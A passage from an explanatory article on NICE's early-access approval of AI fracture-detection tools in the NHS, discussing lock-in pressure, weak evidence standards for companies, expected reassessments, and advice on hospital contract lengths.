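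Early access also creates pressure to confirm that the first decision was right. By the time the evidence is due, hospitals will have connected the software, trained their staff and changed their routines. Lovell and colleagues point out that the NHS probably can't recover the cost of this work if it stops using a tool, and that removing the tool may cost more. The company that wants routine approval is responsible for collecting the data. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't collect the evidence, but there are no agreed standards for the quality of that evidence and no clear penalty for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection. Lovell and colleagues fear that companies will fail to supply the data they promised, as often happened with medicines.

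No product had completed the process when Lovell and colleagues published their article in October 2025, so nobody could yet say how often NICE would reverse an early approval. They expected the first reassessments in 2026. The makers of the four fracture tools are due to submit their evidence in early 2027. NICE has told hospitals to consider, when negotiating the length and price of their contracts, that its recommendations may change. If a tool fails, a hospital that signed for five years will have three more years of payments to justify than one that signed for two.
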